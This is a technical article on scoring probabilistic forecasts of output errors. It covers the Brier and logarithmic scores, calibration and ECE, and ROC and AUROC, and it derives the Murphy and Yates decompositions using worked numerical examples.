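# Calibration and discrimination in probabilistic forecasts: the Murphy decomposition, AUROC and what a safety argument needs

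## Predicted error probabilities and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event, such as rain tomorrow or the death of a patient in surgery, a number between 0 and 1. Machine-learning systems make such forecasts about their own outputs. An image classifier returns a label along with a probability that the label is correct, and a language model can return an answer along with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. People use these probabilities to decide which outputs to trust. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence.

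In an invented example, a component produces 10,000 outputs, and somebody checks them all and finds that 1,000 are wrong. The share of wrong outputs, here 0.10, is the *base rate*, written π. Before the check, each output had a *predicted error probability*, which is the probability assigned to that particular output being wrong. Machine-learning papers more often use *confidence*, which is one minus this number, so a predicted error probability of 0.02 is a confidence of 0.98.

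*Calibration* is how closely the 10,000 numbers match the error rates that the check found. If they are well calibrated, about 42 percent of the outputs marked 0.42 are wrong. *Discrimination* is the extent to which wrong outputs tend to have higher numbers than right ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert call these two properties reliability and resolution, and treat them as independent attributes of a forecast.

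Here are three ways of attaching numbers to the component's outputs.

| Score | Outputs | Wrong among them | Predicted error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| B | 8,000 | 160 | 0.02 |
| B | the other 2,000 | 840 | 0.42 |
| C | the same 8,000 as in B | 160 | 0.001 |
| C | the same 2,000 as in B | 840 | 0.05 |

Score A is just the base rate, written down 10,000 times. Score B sorts the outputs into two groups, and score C keeps those groups but attaches much smaller numbers to them. (The word "score" is unfortunately overloaded. Scores A, B and C are lists of predicted error probabilities; the Brier score, which comes next, is a penalty computed from such a list.)

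### The Brier score

The most common penalty comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about forecasters who "play the system" by issuing the forecast they expect to score well instead of the one they believe. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts that would give them no reason to do so.

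Let $p$ be the predicted error probability of an output, and let $y$ be 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The penalty for that output is $(p-y)^2$. For example, an output with the value 0.42 under score B has a penalty of $(0.42-1)^2 = 0.3364$ if it is wrong and $(0.42-0)^2 = 0.1764$ if it is right. The *Brier score* of the whole list is the mean of all 10,000 penalties. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe's *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* defines it this way for yes-or-no events. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means that every wrong output had the value 1 and every right output had the value 0, and a score of 1 means the reverse.

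Brier's original version added the squared differences for both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. A score from an old meteorology paper may therefore need halving before it is compared with a recent one. Brier's example used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to say 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). Saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44 (0.22).

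### Why the penalty is squared

The squaring matters, because a plain difference would reward dishonesty. Suppose that an output is wrong with true probability $q$ and that the forecaster states $p$. With probability $q$ the penalty is $(1-p)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ it is $p^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
E(p) &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\
&= p^2 - 2pq + q \\
&= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).
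\end{aligned}
$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so the honest statement has a lower expected penalty than any other. With $q = 0.42$, the expected penalty for an honest statement is 0.2436. Rounding up to 0.50 adds 0.0064, and stating 0 raises the expected penalty to 0.42.

If the penalty is the absolute difference $|p-y|$ instead of the square, its expected value is $q + (1-2q)p$, which decreases as $p$ falls towards 0 whenever $q$ is below one half. With $q = 0.42$, reporting the true probability gives an expected penalty of 0.4872, while reporting 0 gives only 0.42. A forecaster scored this way would do best to report 0 for every output that is more likely right than wrong, which includes most outputs of most usable components.

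A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if no other statement does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the misclassification rate is proper but not strictly proper. It only counts whether the stated probability fell on the correct side of one half, so with $q = 0.42$ a forecaster can say 0.42 or 0.01 and expect the same result. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to I. J. Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their inequalities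 are the reverse of the ones here.

Many strictly proper rules exist. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The two differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an output is wrong, lowering its predicted error probability from 0.02 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty only from 0.960 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic penalty (with natural logarithms) from 3.9 to 6.9. At a predicted probability of 0, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat a small difference between two tiny probabilities as that serious. For a component whose rare errors do serious harm, one might well think the difference should be treated that seriously.

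The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues re-analyse, the Korean Space Weather Agency has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse logarithmic score (infinite against 0.587). Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite sample.

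A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but an honest forecaster may know very little. One who knows only the component's base rate does best by reporting 0.10 for every output, which is score A. Brier also saw this, and counted it as a merit of the rule that a forecaster without skill would report the long-run frequency of rain instead of announcing the more likely outcome each time.

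### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

A list of predicted error probabilities is *calibrated* if, among the outputs that have the value $p$, a share $p$ is in fact wrong, and this holds for every value $p$ in the list:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{predicted error probability} = p) = p.$$

Guo and colleagues state the same condition in terms of confidence, so that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The condition applies to groups of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong and cannot show that 0.42 was the correct error probability for it.

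One checks calibration by grouping the outputs by stated value and counting the errors in each group. Brier did this in 1950 for 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7 percent of the time when the forecast probability was below 0.2, and only half the time when it was 0.8 or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the stated probabilities needed adjusting.

A *reliability diagram* plots such a table with the stated value on the horizontal axis and the observed error rate on the vertical. The points for a calibrated list lie on the diagonal. Score C gives two points. The 8,000 outputs marked 0.001 have an observed error rate of 160/8,000, or 0.02, and the 2,000 marked 0.05 have an error rate of 840/2,000, or 0.42. Both points are above the diagonal because errors are more common than predicted. Machine-learning papers usually plot accuracy against confidence instead,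 which puts the same overconfidence *below* the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many outputs each point represents, and a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases. For that reason, Dimitriadis and colleagues add a histogram of the stated values.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. For each group, take the absolute gap between the average stated value and the observed error rate, then average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the outputs:

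$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed error rate}_k - \text{average stated value}_k\,\bigr|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of outputs in group $k$ and $n$ is the total. For score C this is $0.8 \times 0.019 + 0.2 \times 0.37$, or about 0.089. It makes no difference whether one works with error probabilities or with confidences, since the gaps are the same size. Guo and colleagues, who took ECE from earlier work by Naeini and others, also report the largest single gap, the maximum calibration error, for applications where the worst case matters more than the average. For score C that is 0.37, and it belongs to the group that contains most of the errors.

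Scores B and C each have only two distinct values, so the groups are obvious. A real system may produce thousands of distinct values, most of them only once. Someone then has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the answer. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width.

*VOLTA* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with popularising both the diagram and ECE for modern neural networks. Their best-known finding was that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. A 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the two were close in a small network of 1990s design. That result is now dated, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifier were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

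### Discrimination, the ROC curve and AUROC

The question of whether wrong outputs get higher predicted error probabilities comes from a different field, signal detection theory. Engineers and mathematicians who studied faint signals in noisy channels developed the theory in the 1950s, and psychologists soon took it up. Their problem was that an observer's success rate depends both on how well the observer can tell signal from noise and on how readily the observer says "yes".

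Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test in which people see 25 faces they have studied and 25 new ones. One person recognises 84 percent of the studied faces and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for studied faces. Another recognises 98 percent of the studied faces but mistakes half of the new ones. Overall, the first person is right 84 percent of the time and the second 74 percent, but under the theory's simplest model they distinguish studied faces from new ones about equally well. The model assumes that the strength of a memory follows a bell curve of the same width for studied and new faces, and for both people the two curves are about two standard deviations apart. The two people differ in how much evidence they need before saying "yes".

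Considering all possible thresholds avoids this problem. At each threshold, one flags every output whose predicted error probability exceeds it. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that are flagged. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls step by step from 1 to below 0, and joining the points, gives the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection). The curve starts at (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, and ends at (1, 1), where everything is. With a good score, the curve bends towards the upper left corner.

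Score B has only one point in between. Any threshold from 0.02 up to just under 0.42 flags the group of 2,000, which contains 840 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and 1,160 of the 9,000 right ones. The hit rate is 0.84 and the false alarm rate about 0.129.

*AUROC* is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher predicted error probability than a randomly chosen right output, with ties counting half, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. AUROC is 1 when every wrong output has a higher predicted error probability than every right output, and it averages 0.5 when the predictions are assigned at random.

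One can compute the AUROC for score B by counting the 1,000 × 9,000, or 9 million, pairs of one wrong and one right output. The wrong output has the higher number in 6,585,600 pairs, the right output does in 185,600, and the remaining 2,228,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 7.7 million out of 9 million, or 0.856, which is also the area under the two straight pieces of the ROC curve.

This agreement between pairwise comparison and the area under the curve is general. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists, building on earlier results by Green and Swets and by Bamber. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one gave 0.893, the same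 as the area under the curve drawn with straight lines between the points. The five ordered labels were enough to compute an AUROC, even though the reader never stated a probability. Computing ECE or the Brier score would have required someone to convert the labels into probabilities first.

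## How the Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Score C puts the outputs into the same two groups as score B, while score A does not separate them at all. Yet A has a better Brier score than C, 0.0900 against 0.0921. The reason is that the Brier score depends both on the grouping of the outputs and on the numbers attached to the groups. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that separates these two influences:

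$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}.$$

REL (*reliability*) measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. RES (*resolution*) measures how far the groups' error rates differ from the base rate, and higher is better. UNC (*uncertainty*) depends only on the base rate. Some newer papers, such as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), use MCB (miscalibration) and DSC (discrimination) instead of REL and RES.

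### Deriving the identity

Put all outputs with the same predicted error probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ outputs, all with the stated value $p_k$, and a share $r_k$ of them is wrong. The wrong ones each have the penalty $(1-p_k)^2$ and the right ones $p_k^2$, so the mean penalty in the group is

$$r_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-r_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-r_k)^2 + r_k(1-r_k).$$

Expanding the squares, then adding and subtracting $r_k^2$, gives the right-hand side. The same algebra showed that the Brier score is proper, except that the observed error rate $r_k$ now replaces the true probability $q$. For the 2,000 outputs with a score C of 0.05, the mean penalty is 0.1369 + 0.2436, or 0.3805. Changing their score to 0.42, the observed error rate, would remove the 0.1369, but the 0.2436 would remain as long as all 2,000 outputs had the same score.

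The Brier score is the average over the groups, weighted by size:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-r_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,r_k(1-r_k).$$

Now $r_k(1-r_k)$ is the variance of the outcomes inside group $k$, where each outcome is 1 or 0. By the law of total variance, the variance of all 10,000 outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages:

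$$\pi(1-\pi) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,r_k(1-r_k) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(r_k-\pi)^2.$$

(To check this, note that the weighted average of the $r_k$ is $\pi$. The last sum is therefore the weighted average of $r_k^2$ minus $\pi^2$, and the squares cancel.) Solving for the within-group variance and substituting gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{REL}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(r_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{RES}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{UNC}}.$$

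*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has the derivation in these same steps. There is also a version without sums. Draw one output at random, and let $S$ be its predicted error probability and $Y$ its outcome. Then $E[Y\mid S]$ is the error rate among all outputs that have the same number as the one drawn, and

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E\big[(S-E[Y\mid S])^2\big] - \operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid S]) + \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

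The stated values $p_k$ affect RES only by determining which outputs are grouped together. RES cannot exceed UNC, because the variance within groups is never negative, and it equals UNC only if the outputs in each group are all correct or all incorrect.

### The terms for scores A, B and C

| Score | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0644 |
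| C | 0.0277 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0921 |

UNC is 0.10 × 0.90 in every row. Score A has a single group whose error rate is the base rate, so the other two terms are zero. For score B, RES is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.42 − 0.10)², or 0.0256. Score C has the same groups and therefore the same RES. Its REL is 0.8 × 0.019² + 0.2 × 0.37², or 0.0277. The smaller group contributes 99 percent of C's REL but only 83 percent of its ECE, because REL, unlike ECE, squares the gaps.

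A list of predictions has a better Brier score than the constant base rate exactly when its RES is larger than its REL. C's RES is about 0.002 smaller than its REL, so A has the better total, but C is the better one to keep if there is any chance to correct the numbers. Changing C's two values to 0.02 and 0.42 turns it into B, whereas no change to A's single value can improve on 0.0900. C also ranks the outputs exactly as B does, so the two have the same AUROC, 0.856.

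Total Brier scores are just as misleading when they come from different sets of cases. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of two hypothetical diagnosticians with scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10 percent of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, so UNC was 0.09, and forecasting 10 percent for every patient would have scored better than the actual forecasts. Among the second diagnostician's patients, 45 percent had the disease, so UNC was 0.2475, and the forecasts scored slightly better than a constant 45 percent would have.

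*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) reports a similar result for real forecasts of 384 Champions League matches, made with a simple statistical model. The model's Brier score was 0.1849 for both home wins and draws. UNC was 0.2458 for home wins and 0.1875 for draws, while RES was 0.0644 for home wins and only 0.0036 for draws. REL was tiny for both. Draws are less common than home wins, so it is easier to get a low Brier score on them, and the model did so even though its forecasts barely separated drawn matches from the rest. Foulley tried three ways of grouping the forecasts. RES changed somewhat, but it never exceeded 0.0125 for draws or fell below 0.0639 for home wins.

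Forecasters often report the *Brier skill score*, (RES − REL)/UNC, to make comparisons across base rates fairer. It is 0 for A, 0.284 for B and −0.023 for C. In Foulley's data it is 0.248 for home wins and 0.014 for draws. Because it combines poor reliability and poor resolution in one number, it cannot replace the separate terms.

### From Sanders's two terms to Murphy's three

In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders stopped halfway through the derivation above, splitting the Brier score into the miscalibration term and the within-group variance, which he called "resolution". The name can mislead readers of the older literature, because Sanders's resolution is better when it is *lower*. It is 0.0900 for score A and 0.0644 for both B and C.

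*Proper Calibeating* (2026) interprets this quantity as the lowest Brier score that anyone can reach without changing the groups. Yates warns that the forecaster still influences it, even though the formula contains only outcomes, because the forecaster determines the groups by deciding which cases get the same number.

According to Yates, Sanders applied his split to years of weather forecasts in 1973 and found that miscalibration usually contributed much less to the Brier score than within-group variance did. Removing the miscalibration completely would not have made the forecasts much more skilful. Four-day forecasts were worse than one-day forecasts mainly because the forecasters were worse at telling the occasions apart.

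Sanders's resolution makes no allowance for the base rate. If only 1 percent of a component's outputs are wrong, Sanders's resolution is at most 0.0099, even if the predicted error probabilities are pure noise. Murphy worked on several partitions in the early 1970s, including "vector" versions for forecasts that spread probability over more than two outcomes. The earlier vector partition had measures of reliability and resolution. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) kept the reliability measure, apart from a linear rescaling, but introduced a new measure of resolution and a separate term for uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the score one would get by stating the observed frequencies every time.

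For a yes-or-no event, the change rewrites Sanders's resolution as UNC − RES. This cannot alter any ranking within one set of outputs, because UNC is then constant, so Yates says that both versions of resolution reflect the same skill. The change helps when base rates differ, as with the two diagnosticians. Murphy's RES still depends on the base rate, however, because UNC is its upper limit. An RES of 0.019 is close to perfect when 2 percent of outputs are wrong (UNC = 0.0196) but unimpressive when half are wrong (UNC = 0.25).

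### REL and RES as differences between Brier scores

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much simpler route, which compares the forecasts as issued with two other lists. One list is a recalibrated version, in which the observed error rate of each group replaces the stated value. The other repeats the base rate every time. If score C is the list as issued, its recalibrated version is score B and the constant list is score A. The terms are then differences between Brier scores:

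$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{REL} &= \text{Brier}(C) - \text{Brier}(B) = 0.0921 - 0.0644 = 0.0277,\\
\text{RES} &= \text{Brier}(A) - \text{Brier}(B) = 0.0900 - 0.0644 = 0.0256,\\
\text{UNC} &= \text{Brier}(A) = 0.0900.
\end{aligned}
$$

So REL is how much recalibration would improve C's Brier score, and RES is how much better the recalibrated C would score than the base rate. REL − RES + UNC then trivially equals the Brier score of C, because the other terms cancel. The equality between these differences and the sums in Murphy's formula does need a proof, which Siegert gives in an appendix.

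Because the cancellation works for any three numbers, the decomposition also works with a different penalty, a different method of recalibration, or a benchmark other than the constant base rate. The choice of benchmark can change the result considerably. Siegert decomposed 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using the continuous ranked probability score, a counterpart of the Brier score for forecasts of a quantity. RES was 0.079 kelvin when the benchmark was the long-run distribution of temperatures. But European summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer was a tougher benchmark. Against that forecast, RES was only 0.043 kelvin, so a forecaster who knew only the previous summer's temperature could have achieved nearly half of the apparent resolution.

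The same objection could apply to the 0.10 in the example. If the component makes most of its errors on one easily recognised type of task, each type's error rate would be a better benchmark than the overall rate, and some of B's resolution might disappear.

With arbitrary choices, REL or RES can be negative, which is impossible in Murphy's version. A negative REL means the attempted recalibration made the forecasts worse. Siegert fixes this by also allowing the forecasts to be left unchanged or replaced with the benchmark, and using one of those options if it scores better.

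### The same split for other proper scoring rules

The split does not depend much on squared errors. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2009) proved that it exists for every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of possible outcomes. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had proved this for yes-or-no events in 1982, but Bröcker notes that few atmospheric scientists seemed to know their result.

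Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected penalty for stating $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Even an honest forecaster has the expected penalty $e(q)=s(q,q)$, which Bröcker calls the *entropy*. Stating $p$ instead of $q$ costs an extra $d(p,q)=s(p,q)-s(q,q)$, the *divergence*. It is never negative, because the rule is proper. The mean penalty of a list is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,d(p_k,r_k)}_{\text{REL}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,d(\pi,r_k)}_{\text{RES}} + \underbrace{e(\pi)}_{\text{UNC}}.$$

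The proof follows the one for the Brier score. In each group the mean penalty is $d(p_k,r_k)+e(r_k)$, which is the general form of Sanders's split. The remaining step uses the linearity of $s(\pi,r)$ in $r$, which makes its average over the groups $s(\pi,\pi)$, or $e(\pi)$. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) also derives the decomposition from Sanders's split.

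For the Brier score, $e(q)=q(1-q)$ and $d(p,q)=(p-q)^2$, which gives back Murphy's formula. For the logarithmic score,

$$
\begin{aligned}
e(q) &= -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),\\
d(p,q) &= q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, two standard quantities of information theory, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, also spell out. RES becomes the average amount of information that the predicted error probability gives about the outcome. The three scores then have these values:

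| Score | REL | RES | UNC | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.3251 | 0.3251 |
| B | 0 | 0.1106 | 0.3251 | 0.2145 |
| C | 0.1544 | 0.1106 | 0.3251 | 0.3689 |

The order is the same as under the Brier score, but C is now 13 percent worse than A instead of 2 percent. This is partly because C's forecast for the larger group is 0.001, while the error rate there is 0.02. That gap accounts for 21 percent of REL here, compared with 1 percent under the Brier score.

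A result from July 2026 extends one convenient feature of these formulas to predictions of quantities, such as the cost of an insurance claim. Siegert's differences use the outcomes, since each Brier score compares a list with what happened. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prove that the outcomes can drop out of both terms. Their theorem covers every Bregman divergence, a family of penalties for which the best prediction is the mean; squared error is the best-known member. If $L(y,x)$ is the penalty for predicting $x$ when the outcome is $y$, then

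$$\text{REL}=E\big[L(E[Y\mid S],\,S)\big],\qquad \text{RES}=E\big[L(E[Y\mid S],\,E[Y])\big].$$

REL is thus the distance between the predictions and their recalibrated versions, and RES is the distance between the recalibrated versions and the overall mean, both measured with the original penalty. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, this agrees with Bröcker's divergences, and with squared error it is the familiar sum form, so the gain in the present example is small. The gain is larger for insurance claims, where a few enormous outcomes could otherwise dominate the calculation. Although $Y$ no longer appears in the formulas, estimating $E[Y\mid S]$ still requires outcomes.

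### Yates's covariance split

Murphy's decomposition has no term for the direction of the predictions. If the predicted probability of error is 0 for every wrong output and 1 for every right one, RES is as high as it can be, because each group contains only right or only wrong outputs. The error appears only in REL, which is 1. REL also doesn't distinguish between predictions that are all too low and predictions that are wrong in a more complicated way.

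Yates proposed a split that works directly with the stated numbers and needs no groups:

$$\text{Brier} = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(S) + (E[S]-E[Y])^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ is UNC again. Yates calls the squared difference of the means *reliability-in-the-large*, and it is zero when the average prediction equals the base rate. The covariance is positive if wrong outputs get higher predictions on average than right ones, and negative if they get lower ones.

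Score B's average prediction is 0.10, as it should be, and its covariance is 0.0256. Score C's average prediction is only 0.0108, which gives a bias term of 0.0080, and its covariance is only 0.0031, although the groups are the same. Dividing the covariance by $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ gives the gap between the average prediction on wrong outputs and the average prediction on right ones. This gap is 0.284 for B and 0.035 for C, so a person reading C's predictions would see very little difference between wrong and right outputs.

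Yates tried the method on 38 people from two universities in Michigan, who forecast the results of 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so UNC was 0.2275. Only nine people scored better than that, and 15 scored worse than they would have by saying 50 percent for every game. The best forecaster (0.1762) and the worst (0.3686) both underestimated the home teams' chances on average, the worst by less. They differed mainly in covariance. The best forecaster gave home teams a chance that was, on average, 28 percentage points higher in games they won than in games they lost. The worst forecaster gave them a chance about 7 points lower in games they won.

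The covariance split also exposes an awkward relation between Murphy's terms. Yates shows that

$$\text{REL} = \operatorname{Var}(S) + (E[S]-E[Y])^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y) + \text{RES}.$$

REL contains RES as a term, which cancels when we subtract RES to get the Brier score. A developer therefore cannot adjust REL and RES separately, and changing the grouping generally changes both.

Yates's version has an awkwardness of its own, which is that $\operatorname{Var}(S)$ counts as a penalty. A forecaster who took this literally would state the same number every time, and would lose the covariance as well. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rearranges the formula into three terms that are never negative. With $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_Y$ for the standard deviations,

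$$\text{Brier} = (\sigma_S-\sigma_Y)^2 + 2\big(\sigma_S\sigma_Y-\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y)\big) + (E[S]-E[Y])^2.$$

| Score | Mismatch in spread | Covariance deficit | Squared bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.0196 | 0.0448 | 0 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0786 | 0.0055 | 0.0080 | 0.0921 |

All three terms must be zero for a perfect forecast, which Hebling Vieira presents as the advantage of the rearrangement. The rearrangement also makes it easy to see that C's predictions are far too close together, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.3 for the outcomes.

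The rearrangement is less useful as a guide to improving an imperfect forecast. Score A has no covariance deficit, but only because its predictions do not vary. B is perfectly calibrated yet has a mismatch in spread, and trying to remove that mismatch makes the forecast worse. Stretching B's values from 0.02 and 0.42 to 0 and 0.50 reduces the mismatch from 0.0196 to 0.0100, but the covariance deficit rises by more, so the Brier score increases from 0.0644 to 0.0660.

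### Conditioning on the outcome

Murphy's 1973 split starts from the stated value and asks how often such outputs are wrong. In 1987 Murphy and Robert Winkler turned this round. They started from the outcome and looked at the numbers that wrong outputs and right outputs had received:

$$\text{Brier} = \operatorname{Var}(S) - \operatorname{Var}(E[S\mid Y]) + E\big[(E[S\mid Y]-Y)^2\big].$$

Mitchell (2020), in *Score Decompositions in Forecast Verification*, calls these terms refinement, discrimination and correctness, and extends the split beyond yes-or-no events and the Brier score. "Discrimination" here means one particular variance, not the general ability to separate wrong outputs from right ones. The algebra is the same as before with $S$ and $Y$ exchanged. One splits the squared error into a variance within each outcome and a squared distance from the outcome, then applies the law of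 total variance to $S$.

In the example, the ingredients are simple averages:

| Score | Average prediction, wrong outputs | Average prediction, right outputs | Refinement | Discrimination | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.356 | 0.072 | 0.0256 | 0.0073 | 0.0461 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0918 |

Score C gives wrong outputs an average predicted error probability of about 4 percent. This is worrying, but REL and RES don't show it because both average over groups that mix wrong and right outputs. Nearly all of C's correctness term comes from the 1,000 wrong outputs, with the 9,000 right ones contributing less than 0.0001.

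This split is more like the ROC curve than the 1973 one is, because the hit rate and the false alarm rate also come from looking at wrong and right outputs separately. But the ROC curve uses only the order of the numbers, while this split uses only the average and variance of each set, so C's discrimination term is much smaller than B's even though their ROC curves are identical.

Foulley's football forecasts show the same contrast as before when the matches are grouped by result. The forecasts gave an average home-win probability of 63 percent to matches that ended in a home win and 38 percent to the others. The average draw probability was 22 percent for matches that ended in a draw and 20 percent for the others.

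## Why a perfectly calibrated score can fail to separate errors from correct outputs

Foulley's draw forecasts were well calibrated but separated very little. Score A is the extreme case, and a short argument shows why it is possible:

1. Calibration concerns only the error rate within each group of outputs with the same value. It places no condition on which outputs belong together.
2. A list that repeats the base rate has a single group, whose error rate is the base rate. The list is therefore calibrated.
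3. Such a list never gives a wrong output a higher value than a right one.

Zero calibration error does not show that a score separates errors from correct outputs. Score A gives every output the same value, 0.10. Its ECE is |0.10 − 0.10| = 0 because that value matches the observed rate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all 9 million pairs of one wrong and one correct output are ties.

*CALIBER* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) both recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE because a calibrated score can fail to separate errors from correct outputs. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the problem with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one, while another says 50 percent every day. After any even number of days, both have a REL of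 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A forecaster who says 75 percent before rainy days and 25 percent before dry ones has a REL of 0.0625 but still separates them perfectly.

A score can have low calibration error and a good AUROC overall, yet fail to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 produced an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Giving each answer the true probability that an answer to its question would be correct, regardless of the answer itself, produced an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. But all ten answers to a question still had the same confidence, so the score could not help anyone pick the best one.

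Score A's value of 0.10 is accurate and useful for budgeting repairs, even though it doesn't help find the errors. If the component and its tasks stay the same, somebody using score A can expect about 100 errors in the next 1,000 outputs, whereas score C would lead them to expect about 11.

It is also possible that no score could separate the errors from the correct outputs. If every output had the same 10 percent chance of being wrong, 0.10 would be the best possible prediction for each one. Hoessly (2025) makes this point about clinical models in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. A model whose Brier score is close to that of the constant prediction is not necessarily bad, because the patients' true risks may all be close to the average. A RES of 0 can therefore mean either that the forecaster missed differences in risk or that the outputs did not differ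 in risk. In the invented example, the forecaster missed differences, since score B picks out 2,000 outputs with an error rate of 42 percent.

### Only the constant has neither miscalibration nor resolution

Suppose a calibrated list has a RES of 0. RES is a weighted sum of the squares $(r_k-\pi)^2$, so every group's error rate $r_k$ must equal the base rate $\pi$. Because the list is calibrated, every stated value $p_k$ equals $r_k$, so every stated value is $\pi$ and the list is constant. Foulley mentions this uniqueness result and credits it to Bröcker.

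If the scores don't have to be calibrated, many other lists of scores also have zero resolution. For example, suppose half of the outputs have a score of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, with 500 errors in each half. Both halves have an error rate of 0.1, so RES is 0, but REL is 0.0025.

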